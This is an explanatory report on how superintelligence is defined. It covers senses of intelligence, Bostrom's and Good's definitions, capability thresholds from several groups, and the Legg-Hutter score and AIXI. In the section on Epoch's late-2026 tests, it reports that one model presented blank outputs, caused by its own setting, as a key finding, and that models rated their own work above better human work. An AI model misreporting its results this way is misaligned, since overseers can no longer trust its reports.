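# Superintelligence: what the word means, how intelligence comes in degrees, and whether it has limits

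## What do "intelligence" and "superintelligence" mean?

In the usual technical sense, a superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields, from mathematics to persuasion. A machine of that kind is called an artificial superintelligence (ASI). Nobody has built one. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1960s, partly because it bears on where AI is heading. It also raises the older question of whether human intelligence is near the highest level possible or far below it. The answers depend on what "intelligence" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

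### Goal success, skill and learning efficiency

In one sense, intelligence is the ability to reach goals. The best-known version of this definition came in 2007 from the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who described intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. By this definition, an agent that reaches its goals by brute calculation is as intelligent as one that reaches them equally well by insight. Legg and Hutter also turned the definition into a formula, which is relevant to the later question of whether all minds fit on one scale.

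A more everyday sense is skill, or how well someone or something does a given task. School exams and chess ratings measure skill, and so do most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI systems. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) complained that his field still relied on this sense when it compared machines with people at board games and video games. He argued that developers can get a system to any level of skill at a fixed task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, and that the system can still fail when the task changes a little.

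Chollet's alternative is learning efficiency, or in his own term "skill-acquisition efficiency": how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and practice. He stated it in the language of algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a thing by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Without its weights and its averaging over possible training histories, the measure has roughly this shape:

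intelligence (over some range of tasks) ≈ skill gained × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

"Difficulty of generalising" is the distance between what the system has met before and what it must now do. A system scores well if it becomes highly skilled at very unfamiliar tasks with little practice and little built-in knowledge, but not if it reaches the same skill after seeing a million near-copies of the test. The measure is relative to a range of tasks, so it doesn't give a figure for intelligence independent of those tasks.

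*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue whose title nearly repeats Chollet's, grants that learning efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. The doubt seems fair, since a mind that took a thousand years to understand all of physics would rate poorly for efficiency, but few people would call it unintelligent.

A system can be highly intelligent in one of the three senses and not in another. Stockfish, a free chess program, beats every human player, so its skill at chess is superhuman. But its goal success across environments is close to zero, because it can perceive and act on only chess positions. As for learning efficiency, Stockfish learns nothing from the game it is playing. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself chess from the rules alone, but it played tens of millions of games against itself to do so,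 far more than a person could play in a lifetime.

A ten-year-old loses to the engine every time, but can pick up an unfamiliar card game after one explanation and a couple of hands. The same child can also find the way home, calm a younger brother and talk a parent into a later bedtime. The child may be only modestly good at any one of these, but has a very wide range of skills and needs little practice to learn a new one.

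Large language models are a difficult case. They are programs trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, and they can then answer questions or carry out work on a computer. The strongest ones outdo most specialists on many written tasks, so they clearly have skill. They can achieve a broad range of goals where text or a screen is enough, but they do much worse where the job needs hands. Whether such a model outperforms the child in this sense depends on which environments one counts and how much weight each gets.

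A model's learning efficiency depends on what counts as experience. A model trains on thousands of times more words than a child hears while growing up, so it learns very inefficiently if that training counts. But once trained, it can often infer a new rule from three or four examples in its instructions. *PotARCin* (2026) adopts a narrower reading of Chollet, which treats the examples within a task as the experience and the rule as the skill, and doesn't count the earlier training.

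Chollet built a test for this kind of inference, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For some years the results supported the view that language models had skill without much learning efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions, still relies on that gap when it argues that a system can know more than an educated adult and "remain near the floor" on novel reasoning. It cites the best 2025 competition entry, which solved only 24% of a harder version, ARC-AGI-2.

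Models now score close to the maximum on the original version of the test, according to *PotARCin*, but it is less clear what such a score means. Chollet's objection to chess also applies to his own test, because if a laboratory trains a model on enough ARC-like puzzles, a high score may reflect that training rather than intelligence. *PotARCin* therefore keeps the original version and examines whether a solver that produces the right grid has a rule it can reuse on closely related problems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a different concern, that the puzzles measure little beyond skill at that class of puzzle.

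### From the ultraintelligent machine to superintelligence

The modern idea of superintelligence goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". By this definition, the machine has to outperform the cleverest person at each intellectual activity. Good then observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. From this he forecast an "intelligence explosion". His inference would also hold for a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines.

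Good also thought that building one would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He offered a "subassembly theory" of how the brain physically stores meaning and memories, which modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that groups of brain cells act together as units. Later definitions left out such claims about how the brain works or how to build the machine.

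The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to establish the current use of the word "superintelligence". His 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* tentatively defined it more loosely, as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

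The two definitions differ in small but important ways. The later one replaces "the best human brains" with "humans", without specifying which humans. It also replaces "smarter" with "cognitive performance", which moves the definition towards skill and success at goals. Neither definition puts a number on "much" or "greatly". Neither mentions learning efficiency, though it is probably implied. "Virtually all domains" presumably includes sciences that nobody has founded yet, and a mind that could not learn would fall behind people in those sciences, however much it knew at the start.

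Both of Bostrom's definitions leave a good deal open:

- **How the mind is built.** In 1998 Bostrom mentioned a digital computer, a network of computers and cultured brain tissue as possibilities. The 2014 book adds routes through biological enhancement of people and through the detailed copying of a human brain in software. This is why "superintelligence" and "ASI" are not quite the same word.
- **Whether it is conscious.** A superintelligence might have experiences or might have none. The definition concerns what it can do, so someone who believes that no machine could ever feel anything can still accept that a machine could be superintelligent.
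- **What it wants.** Nothing in either wording makes the mind kind, hostile, ambitious or obedient.

Bostrom wrote in 1998 that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, even though they do things that no individual could. He argued that they are not intellects and that they are worse than one person at some tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By 2014 he allowed that a group of minds could count as a superintelligence if its organisation made it capable enough.

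### Knowledge, power and goals

Intelligence is different from knowledge, though people often confuse the two. A library holds more facts than any of its readers but can't use them. The two are still connected, because knowledge contributes directly to skill. In Chollet's ratio, however, knowledge is part of the denominator, so training on most of what people have published raises a model's skill but counts against its efficiency.

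Power is the ability to change the world, and it depends on money, allies, legal authority and physical reach as well as intelligence. A general of ordinary ability has more power than a chess champion. A superintelligence on a disconnected computer would have very little, unless it could persuade someone to help. Great intelligence may reliably lead to power given time, but that is an empirical claim that critics dispute, and it doesn't follow from the definition.

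The distinction between intelligence and goals is the most contested of these. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant mind might care only about how many paperclips exist. He can say this because he uses "intelligence" here to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a mind can plan well for a silly goal. Philosophers who follow Kant in thinking that reason itself has moral content reply that a good enough reasoner would work out what it ought to want and be motivated by that conclusion.

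The disagreement is about whether reasoning well includes reasoning about ends. If it includes only reasoning about means, the orthogonality thesis follows with little further argument. Bostrom's 1998 wording is slightly in tension with the thesis, because "general wisdom" in ordinary speech includes some sense of what is worth wanting. His 2014 definition omits that phrase. Most of the technical literature uses the narrower reading, which lets one ask how intelligent a mind is without first deciding whether its aims are good.

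### AGI, narrow systems and "hyperintelligence"

Superintelligence differs from both narrow superhuman systems and artificial general intelligence (AGI). A narrow superhuman system beats every human in one field but cannot work outside it. The chess engine Stockfish is one, and Bostrom made the same point about the chess program Deep Fritz in his book. AGI is roughly as capable as a typical person on most intellectual tasks, so it has the breadth that Stockfish lacks but not the large advantage over people that superintelligence requires.

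People disagree about what AGI means because they rely on the different senses of intelligence above. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems easily meet them, while definitions based on skill acquisition can be so narrow that they test only one kind of abstract puzzle. AGI also doesn't have to come before superintelligence. A system could be far better than people in some fields and worse in others until it pulled ahead in nearly all of them, without ever resembling a typical person.

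"Hyperintelligence" has no settled technical meaning, and no agreed scale places it above superintelligence. Writers mostly use the two words as synonyms, though they sometimes use "hyperintelligence" to suggest something grander. The most prominent use is in *Novacene: The Coming Age of Hyperintelligence* (2019), by the British scientist James Lovelock, who uses the word for a kind of electronic life and an age of the Earth's history. He expected this life to arise from present AI systems, to design and improve itself, and to succeed humanity as the planet's leading intelligence. He called these beings cyborgs, although they would contain no flesh.

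### The US government's "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 the term acquired a second, official meaning. President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between two replacements. "Super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

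Under the order, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026). The stated reason, as paraphrased in *Trump Renames AI 'Super Intelligence' in New Executive Order* (Williams, 2026), is that the technology increasingly does more than imitate or automate particular aspects of human intelligence. But the phrase already had a specialized meaning, and *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes the change as a rebranding with "an existing term of art".

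For now, the order borrows its definition of AI from *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, which describes a machine-based system that, for objectives that humans define, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This official sense involves no comparison with human ability. A program that recommends films fits the definition, and Stockfish very likely does too. A real superintelligence might fit it less well if it had come to pursue objectives that no human had set.

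The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose legislative language for a federal definition of "super intelligence", along with possible changes to the existing definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November 2026. No proposed text seems to have become public by early December, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately. A proposal would not change the law until Congress enacted it.

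Until then, both terms will be in use. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, advises organisations to expect "SI" in federal material while state laws, contracts and their own policies go on using "AI" for the same systems. Spelling doesn't reliably show which meaning a writer intends, since the summary above Dickey's own article writes the government's phrase as one word, "superintelligence".

In this report, "superintelligence" means what Bostrom uses it to mean, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields, however it is constructed. "ASI" means artificial superintelligence, and "AI" has its ordinary meaning.

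## How far above humans must a system be, and above which humans?

Bostrom's definition leaves open which humans a superintelligence must exceed, in which fields, and how much counts as "greatly". Laboratories, forecasters and legislators have since written their own definitions, which differ so much that the same system could be a superintelligence under one and fall well short under another.

### The "Levels of AGI" grid

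The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems by performance and generality. The lowest level of performance is "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person. Above it are "competent" (the median of skilled adults), "expert" (the 90th percentile), "exceptional" (the 99th) and "superhuman" (better than every human). A system is also either narrow or general. To count as general, it has to reach its level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks don't count. Stockfish is a superhuman narrow system, and ASI is a superhuman general one.

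The percentiles compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, the sample includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English, so a program can't earn a high rating just by writing better than people who never learned the language.

The top level of the grid has no equivalent of Bostrom's "greatly", so a system that beat the best human only slightly on most tasks would count as ASI. This standard is higher than it sounds, because the best human at tax law and the best at organic chemistry are different people. A system that narrowly beat the best person in each of most subjects would have a breadth of expertise that no human has ever had.

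Critics have mostly focused on the other axis, generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of it. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the original framework by Morris and colleagues treats generality as binary. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified more fully, and that there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels. Morris and colleagues concede much of this. They propose no benchmark and leave open which tasks belong in one. They also don't fix the share of tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high but probably not 100%.

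### The AI Futures Project's ladder

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, defines its milestones by the stages in which AI might take over AI research. The lower milestones therefore compare a system with the staff of an AI company rather than with people in general.

The ladder originally began with the "superhuman coder". AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines this as a system that would let a company use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty agents for every human research engineer it has. Each agent must finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The group has since moved to a less demanding milestone, the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes it as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI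 for coding.

The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers who had no AI. The higher milestones also cover work beyond AI research. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can match or beat the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets a hypothetical test for this, in which the system gets the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It must then be able to fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, though not all at once.

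ASI faces the same jobs but needs a large lead, and here the group puts a number on "greatly". The gap between an ASI and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional:

*s*(ASI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median professional)]

The quantity *s* is a distance from the median in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread in a population. An AI's *s* depends on how rare a person of its ability would be among unlimited people produced by the same process as the real population, as if on parallel Earths. The bell curve converts that rarity into standard deviations. Because *s* is measured from the median, an ASI must be three times as far above the median as the best human.

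If the best human at some task is a one-in-a-million performer, about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, an ASI would have to be about 14.3 standard deviations above the median. Fewer than one person in 10^45 would perform at that level. Only about 10^11 people have ever lived, so nobody could observe such a person. The one-in-10^45 figure depends entirely on the bell curve keeping its shape that far out.

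The "median professional" is hypothetical too. The group means the person who would be the median performer if everyone who took the SAT, the American university entrance test, had trained for the job. Otherwise the margin would depend on how many people enter each profession and how good they are.

### A public statement and a Senate bill

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" seems most naturally to mean each person taken singly, but it could also mean everyone working together, which is a far higher bar.

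*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security, uses a similar phrase, "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks", and prefers it to AGI, which it considers too vague to be useful. It notes that a system that can't fold clothes might not qualify as AGI but could still threaten national security. For policy, it recommends watching specific dangerous abilities instead, such as advanced cyberattack, expert virology and autonomous AI research.

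Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the US Senate in September 2025. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and can potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. It also covers AI that someone could easily modify to have all these properties.

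Under this wording, matching humans is enough, so the bill would apply to much of what other writers call AGI. The bill's condition about escaping control is also not part of Bostrom's definition, which concerns only how capable a mind is. Both choices make some sense in a law meant to let a regulator act early, but they make the bill a poor guide to what "superintelligence" means elsewhere.

### DeepMind's bar, and why it has a date

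A later DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a much higher bar. It uses "AGI" for a system roughly as intelligent as a single median human, but an ASI must outperform large groups of human experts in virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The paper compares ASI with groups partly because one AI can run as millions of copies at once, and it is unclear whether those copies count as an individual or a crowd.

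Any definition relative to humans sets a threshold that moves with human performance. An engineer with a laptop can do calculations that would have occupied an office of clerks in 1930, although the engineer's brain is no better than theirs. Textbooks and schooling also raise human performance, so a system with fixed abilities can drop from above the threshold to below it. In the extreme case the comparison no longer works, because humans could match an artificial superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task.

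Genewein and colleagues deal with this by fixing the date of the humans' technology. Their ASI must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level humans who spend ten years on a single problem or task. Each group is about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, and has only the technology and "cultural artifacts", such as textbooks, available in 2010. The ASI must also finish the same tasks faster, say by a factor of ten or more. A group of 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 person-years of work, and the ASI would have to do better in about one year.

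The date is there so that such a group could not build an ASI first and hand it the problem, but the group could still build narrow systems. In 2010, chess engines were already stronger than the world champion. DeepMind itself produced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, before the end of 2020 and with far fewer than tens of thousands of people. On a strict reading, then, an ASI might have to beat a group that had built its own AlphaFold along the way.

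The paper also considers a definition that doesn't refer to a date. A system would count as an ASI if it performed virtually the same alone as it did together with a large group of humans. Something similar has happened in chess. For some years after computers overtook the world champion, a strong player with an engine could still improve on the engine alone, but today the player adds little if anything.

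The paper calls this "human obsolescence" and notes that the bar could be much higher than the dated one, if people with AI tools can keep contributing far into the superintelligent range. It rejects the definition for wrongly suggesting that people would no longer be needed. Even if humans had no cognitive work left to add, someone would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile. That seems a better objection to the name than to the definition, which has the advantage that it could be tested by comparing results with and without people.

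Other groups handle tools differently. The AI Futures Project compares AI with humans who can use any tool except AI. Morris and colleagues leave the question open and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. This approach is sensible for deciding whether to use a machine this year, but a fixed comparator is more useful for measuring how far machines have come over several decades.

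| Threshold | Human comparator | Range of tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | None; equalling is enough |
| ASI (Morris and colleagues) | Every human | Most cognitive tasks | Any lead |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None; equalling is enough |
| ASI (AI Futures Project) | Best human | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Twice the gap from median professional to best human |
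| Statement on Superintelligence | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" better |
| Senate bill | Unspecified | Most domains or tasks | None; matching is enough |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of experts, ten years, 2010 technology | Virtually all human activities | Reliably better and about ten times faster |
| Human obsolescence (Genewein and colleagues) | The same AI with a large group of humans | General intelligence overall | Humans add almost nothing |

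Definitions disagree about an AI slightly better than the top specialist in virtually every subject. The "Levels of AGI" grid classifies it as an ASI, while the AI Futures Project calls it only a TED-AI. The dated DeepMind definition counts it as an ASI only if its copies, working together, can also outdo an entire research field. Genewein and colleagues allow that even a system that reaches only expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be "a form of artificial superintelligence".

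### Where the models of late 2026 stand

Much of the best evidence on general ability comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tried to automate its own staff's work. In the first full round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks from that work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch marked the results against the standards it applies to its employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

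*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. That score is still a failure, because someone has to find and fix the remaining faults. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's house style, put so much into a chart that it was hard to read.

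Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. But two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

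AI's failure on every task is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task before publishing the October results. Fable 5.1 usually did that task acceptably at the first try, and a test that drops the tasks AI has mastered will always tend to show AI failing. Still, the remaining tasks are ordinary office work, and a system that can't do them to an employee's standard isn't better than every human at most things, let alone better than a research field. Current models therefore meet none of the definitions of ASI in the table, with the possible exception of the Senate bill's. Whether they meet that one would depend on which humans a court took as the standard and how it read the condition about escaping control.

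The lower thresholds are harder to judge. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT "emerging AGI" in September 2023, and today's models are clearly at least that. Whether they are "competent" is untested, since no agreed set of tasks exists and Epoch's employees are probably well above the median skilled adult. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI, which matches a median human, with "competent AGI", but the grid from Morris and colleagues uses the median *skilled* adult. The median adult, unlike the median programmer, can't write a working program. Current models easily beat the median adult at most specialised written work, though there are doubts about whether they match that adult at such things as learning on the job. Whether they match the median skilled adult is a much more open question.

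Ethan Mollick, who writes about the practical use of AI, tried a definition close to the "expert" level, in which a system must be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged that the model "almost" met this standard, with important gaps inside many tasks.

Epoch's results are direct evidence that AI has not reached the TED-AI level on the AI Futures ladder, because Epoch's tasks are the kind of remote work that such a system would automate. Lifland and colleagues also treat TED-AI and the Superhuman AI Researcher as still to come. The Automated Coder was still a forecast in August 2026 too, although models were already doing a great deal of programming.

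### Testing without a human answer key

It is fairly easy to show that a system is below some level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, as Morris and colleagues point out. Showing that a system is above every human is much harder, because most tests rely on people to supply the answers or mark the responses.

Epoch's test illustrates the difficulty. Full marks mean work as good as an employee's, so a research article better than any employee could write would score 100% as well. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, builds the same limit into a formula. The scale has ten axes, such as planning and memory, and each converts a raw result *r* into a score:

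score = (*r* − *L*) ÷ (*U* − *L*), cut off at 0 and 1

Here *L* is a strong baseline and *U* a reference target, for instance the performance of a team of experts. Once a system reaches the target, its score stays at 1. If *L* is 40 and *U* is 80, a system with 80 and one with 800 both score 1. Chojecki defines superintelligence as being better than humans at any task and uses a separate measure, the rate of self-improvement, to argue that a lower-level agent would eventually become superintelligent. That argument predicts the agent's future ability, but it can't replace a measurement of that ability once the agent is superintelligent.

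Testers can score some tasks without relying on human answers. Chess engines play each other, and the rules determine who won. Laboratory measurements of proteins showed how accurate AlphaFold's predictions were. A computer can check a formal proof that no human could have found, and anyone can check a forecast by waiting. Testers can therefore measure superhuman ability wherever checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

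Much important work has no answer key, such as choosing which research project to start or judging whether a diplomatic strategy was the best one available. Human judges can sometimes recognise better work than they could do themselves, but the further a system gets ahead of them, the less reliable their judgement becomes. AI judges are not yet a good substitute, since the models in Epoch's November test rated their own output above better human work. The AI Futures Project partly avoids the problem by asking which workers a company would rather keep. A company can answer that from its results without understanding every step, though the results may take years to arrive and have many causes.

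Breadth makes all this worse, because no test can include every task. Morris and colleagues therefore suggest a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to. If a system keeps passing, its undiscovered failures eventually become too specialised to matter in practice. This is reasonable for AGI, where people can supply and mark the new tasks. For ASI, testers would need a steady supply of tasks that are beyond every human yet easy to check.

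DeepMind's bar also lacks a human result to compare with. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, a version of the Navier–Stokes problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. On this one problem the agents may well have beaten what tens of thousands of coordinated experts could do in ten years with the technology of 2010, but nobody can be sure because no such group has ever worked on it.

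## Can all minds be ranked on one scale?

A definition of superintelligence only needs a comparison with people, but a scale would put every possible mind in order, including minds whose work no human could assess. An ordinal scale would only rank them, while a cardinal scale would also measure how much they differ. People assume a cardinal scale when they call a machine "twice as intelligent" as a person. The most serious attempt at such a scale is the formula that Legg and Hutter derived from their definition of intelligence as success at achieving goals in many environments.

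### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, scored an agent by a weighted sum of its results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over all μ in *E*

- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything the agent has perceived and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
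- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 and stands for the goal. In a chess environment, for instance, it would arrive when the agent won.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a program can compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
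- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on the "reference machine", a universal computer that someone has to choose in advance.
- Υ, the capital Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Infinitely many environments can't all count equally, so some weighting is necessary. Legg and Hutter chose this one to express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Ordinary intelligence tests rely on the same principle. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if the rule is "add two", but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four terms and gives 58 for the fifth. A tester marks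 58 wrong only because its formula is more complicated.

The averaging also separates intelligence from luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks of each one, "Yes or no?" Every "yes" wins the note until the thirteenth round, when a "yes" gets the player shot. Someone not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say "no" in that round and live. But a world where "yes" always wins the note has a shorter program, so it counts for more in the average, and the player who spots the pattern gets the higher score overall.

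Simple agents rank in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores low because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A program that only keeps a table of which actions have worked well after which observations ranks above Deep Blue, and a version with a longer memory ranks higher still.

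Looking ahead helps too. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent stands by a playground slide. It gets a small reward for each turn it rests at the bottom and nothing for climbing, but sliding down earns sixteen times the reward that resting would on the same turn. An agent that considers only the next reward will never choose to climb.

*V* also depends on a choice about how much early rewards should count. Suppose a cautious agent earns 0.9 a turn from the start, while an explorer earns 0.2 a turn for 80 turns and 1.0 a turn after that. After 100 turns the cautious agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid picking a cut-off by capping the total reward in each environment, so the environment determines how much early success counts.

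### Changing the reference machine

A toy version with three environments shows how much the score depends on the reference machine. "Lever" rewards pulling the same lever every time, "Switch" rewards alternating between two levers, and "Maze" rewards finding the way out of a maze. A generalist agent scores 0.8 in both Lever and Switch and 0.2 in Maze. A maze specialist scores 0.2 in both Lever and Switch and 1.0 in Maze.

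Machine A is an ordinary computer, and the maze needs the longest program on it. Machine B has the maze built in, so a one-bit program is enough to run it, while Lever and Switch need slightly longer programs than on machine A. Real programs would be far longer, but the arithmetic would be the same.

| | Lever | Switch | Maze | Generalist's score | Specialist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 2 bits (weight 1/4) | 3 bits (1/8) | 5 bits (1/32) | 0.31 | 0.11 |
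| Machine B | 4 bits (weight 1/16) | 5 bits (1/32) | 1 bit (1/2) | 0.18 | 0.52 |

On machine A the generalist scores 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/32, or about 0.31, nearly three times the specialist's score. On machine B the specialist scores about three times as much as the generalist, even though neither agent has changed.

Switching machines changes *K* by no more than a constant, because any universal computer can imitate any other using a fixed interpreter program. Mathematicians often regard the choice of machine as harmless for this reason. In the toy case the constant is 4 bits, which is negligible for a program of a million bits. But *K* is an exponent in the score, so a difference of 4 bits changes a weight by a factor of 16.

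Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent there is a reference machine on which it scores almost nothing while other agents score almost the maximum.

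For any agent, their proof uses a world in which the agent's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Some reference machine gives this world 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, the agent scores below 0.001, however well it does elsewhere, and every agent that starts with a different action scores above 0.999. Leike and Hutter also proved that, conversely, any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can get arbitrarily close to the top score with a suitable choice of reference machine.

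Without weights, the score cannot rank any agent above another. Agent X would rank above agent Y only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens when all computable environments are included. If X does better than Y in one environment, there is another that rewards exactly what Y does and gives X nothing. The result is related to the "no free lunch" theorems about learning.

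### AIXI, the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000, some years before the score. It works in four steps:

1. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in.
2. Before any experience, it gives each hypothesis the weight 2^(−*K*), so simpler worlds start out as more probable.
3. After each observation and reward, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The new weight of a hypothesis is its old weight, times the probability that it gave to what just happened, divided by the average probability that all the hypotheses gave to it.
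4. It works out the expected future reward of each available action, averaged over all the hypotheses with their current weights and assuming the best choices later on. It takes the best action and goes back to step 3.

Suppose only two hypotheses are left. The first, with weight 2/3, is that the lever always gives a reward. The second, with weight 1/3, is that it gives one half the time. The lever is pulled and gives a reward. The weighted average probability of that was 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, so the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 2/3 ÷ 5/6 = 0.8 and the weight of the second falls to 0.2. If the lever ever fails to give a reward, the weight of the first hypothesis drops to zero and stays there.

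AIXI needs no separate rule for curiosity. An experiment is worth running whenever the knowledge gained would raise later rewards by more than the reward given up to run it, and the calculation in step 4 already includes this.

AIXI is defined so that no agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. But it isn't the best agent in every environment. For example, it would be shot in the thirteenth round of the game, like every other sensible player. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a way of learning, so a trained language model should be compared with AIXI after it has seen the same training data. Even then, a specialised system might do better on a particular set of tests. AIXI is certain to overtake it only as the tests cover more and more of the computable tasks.

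AIXI is at the top of the scale. Leike and Hutter point out that a stored table of AIXI's first moves would score almost as well, if it were long enough that later rewards hardly mattered. Many people would hesitate to call such a table nearly the most intelligent thing possible.

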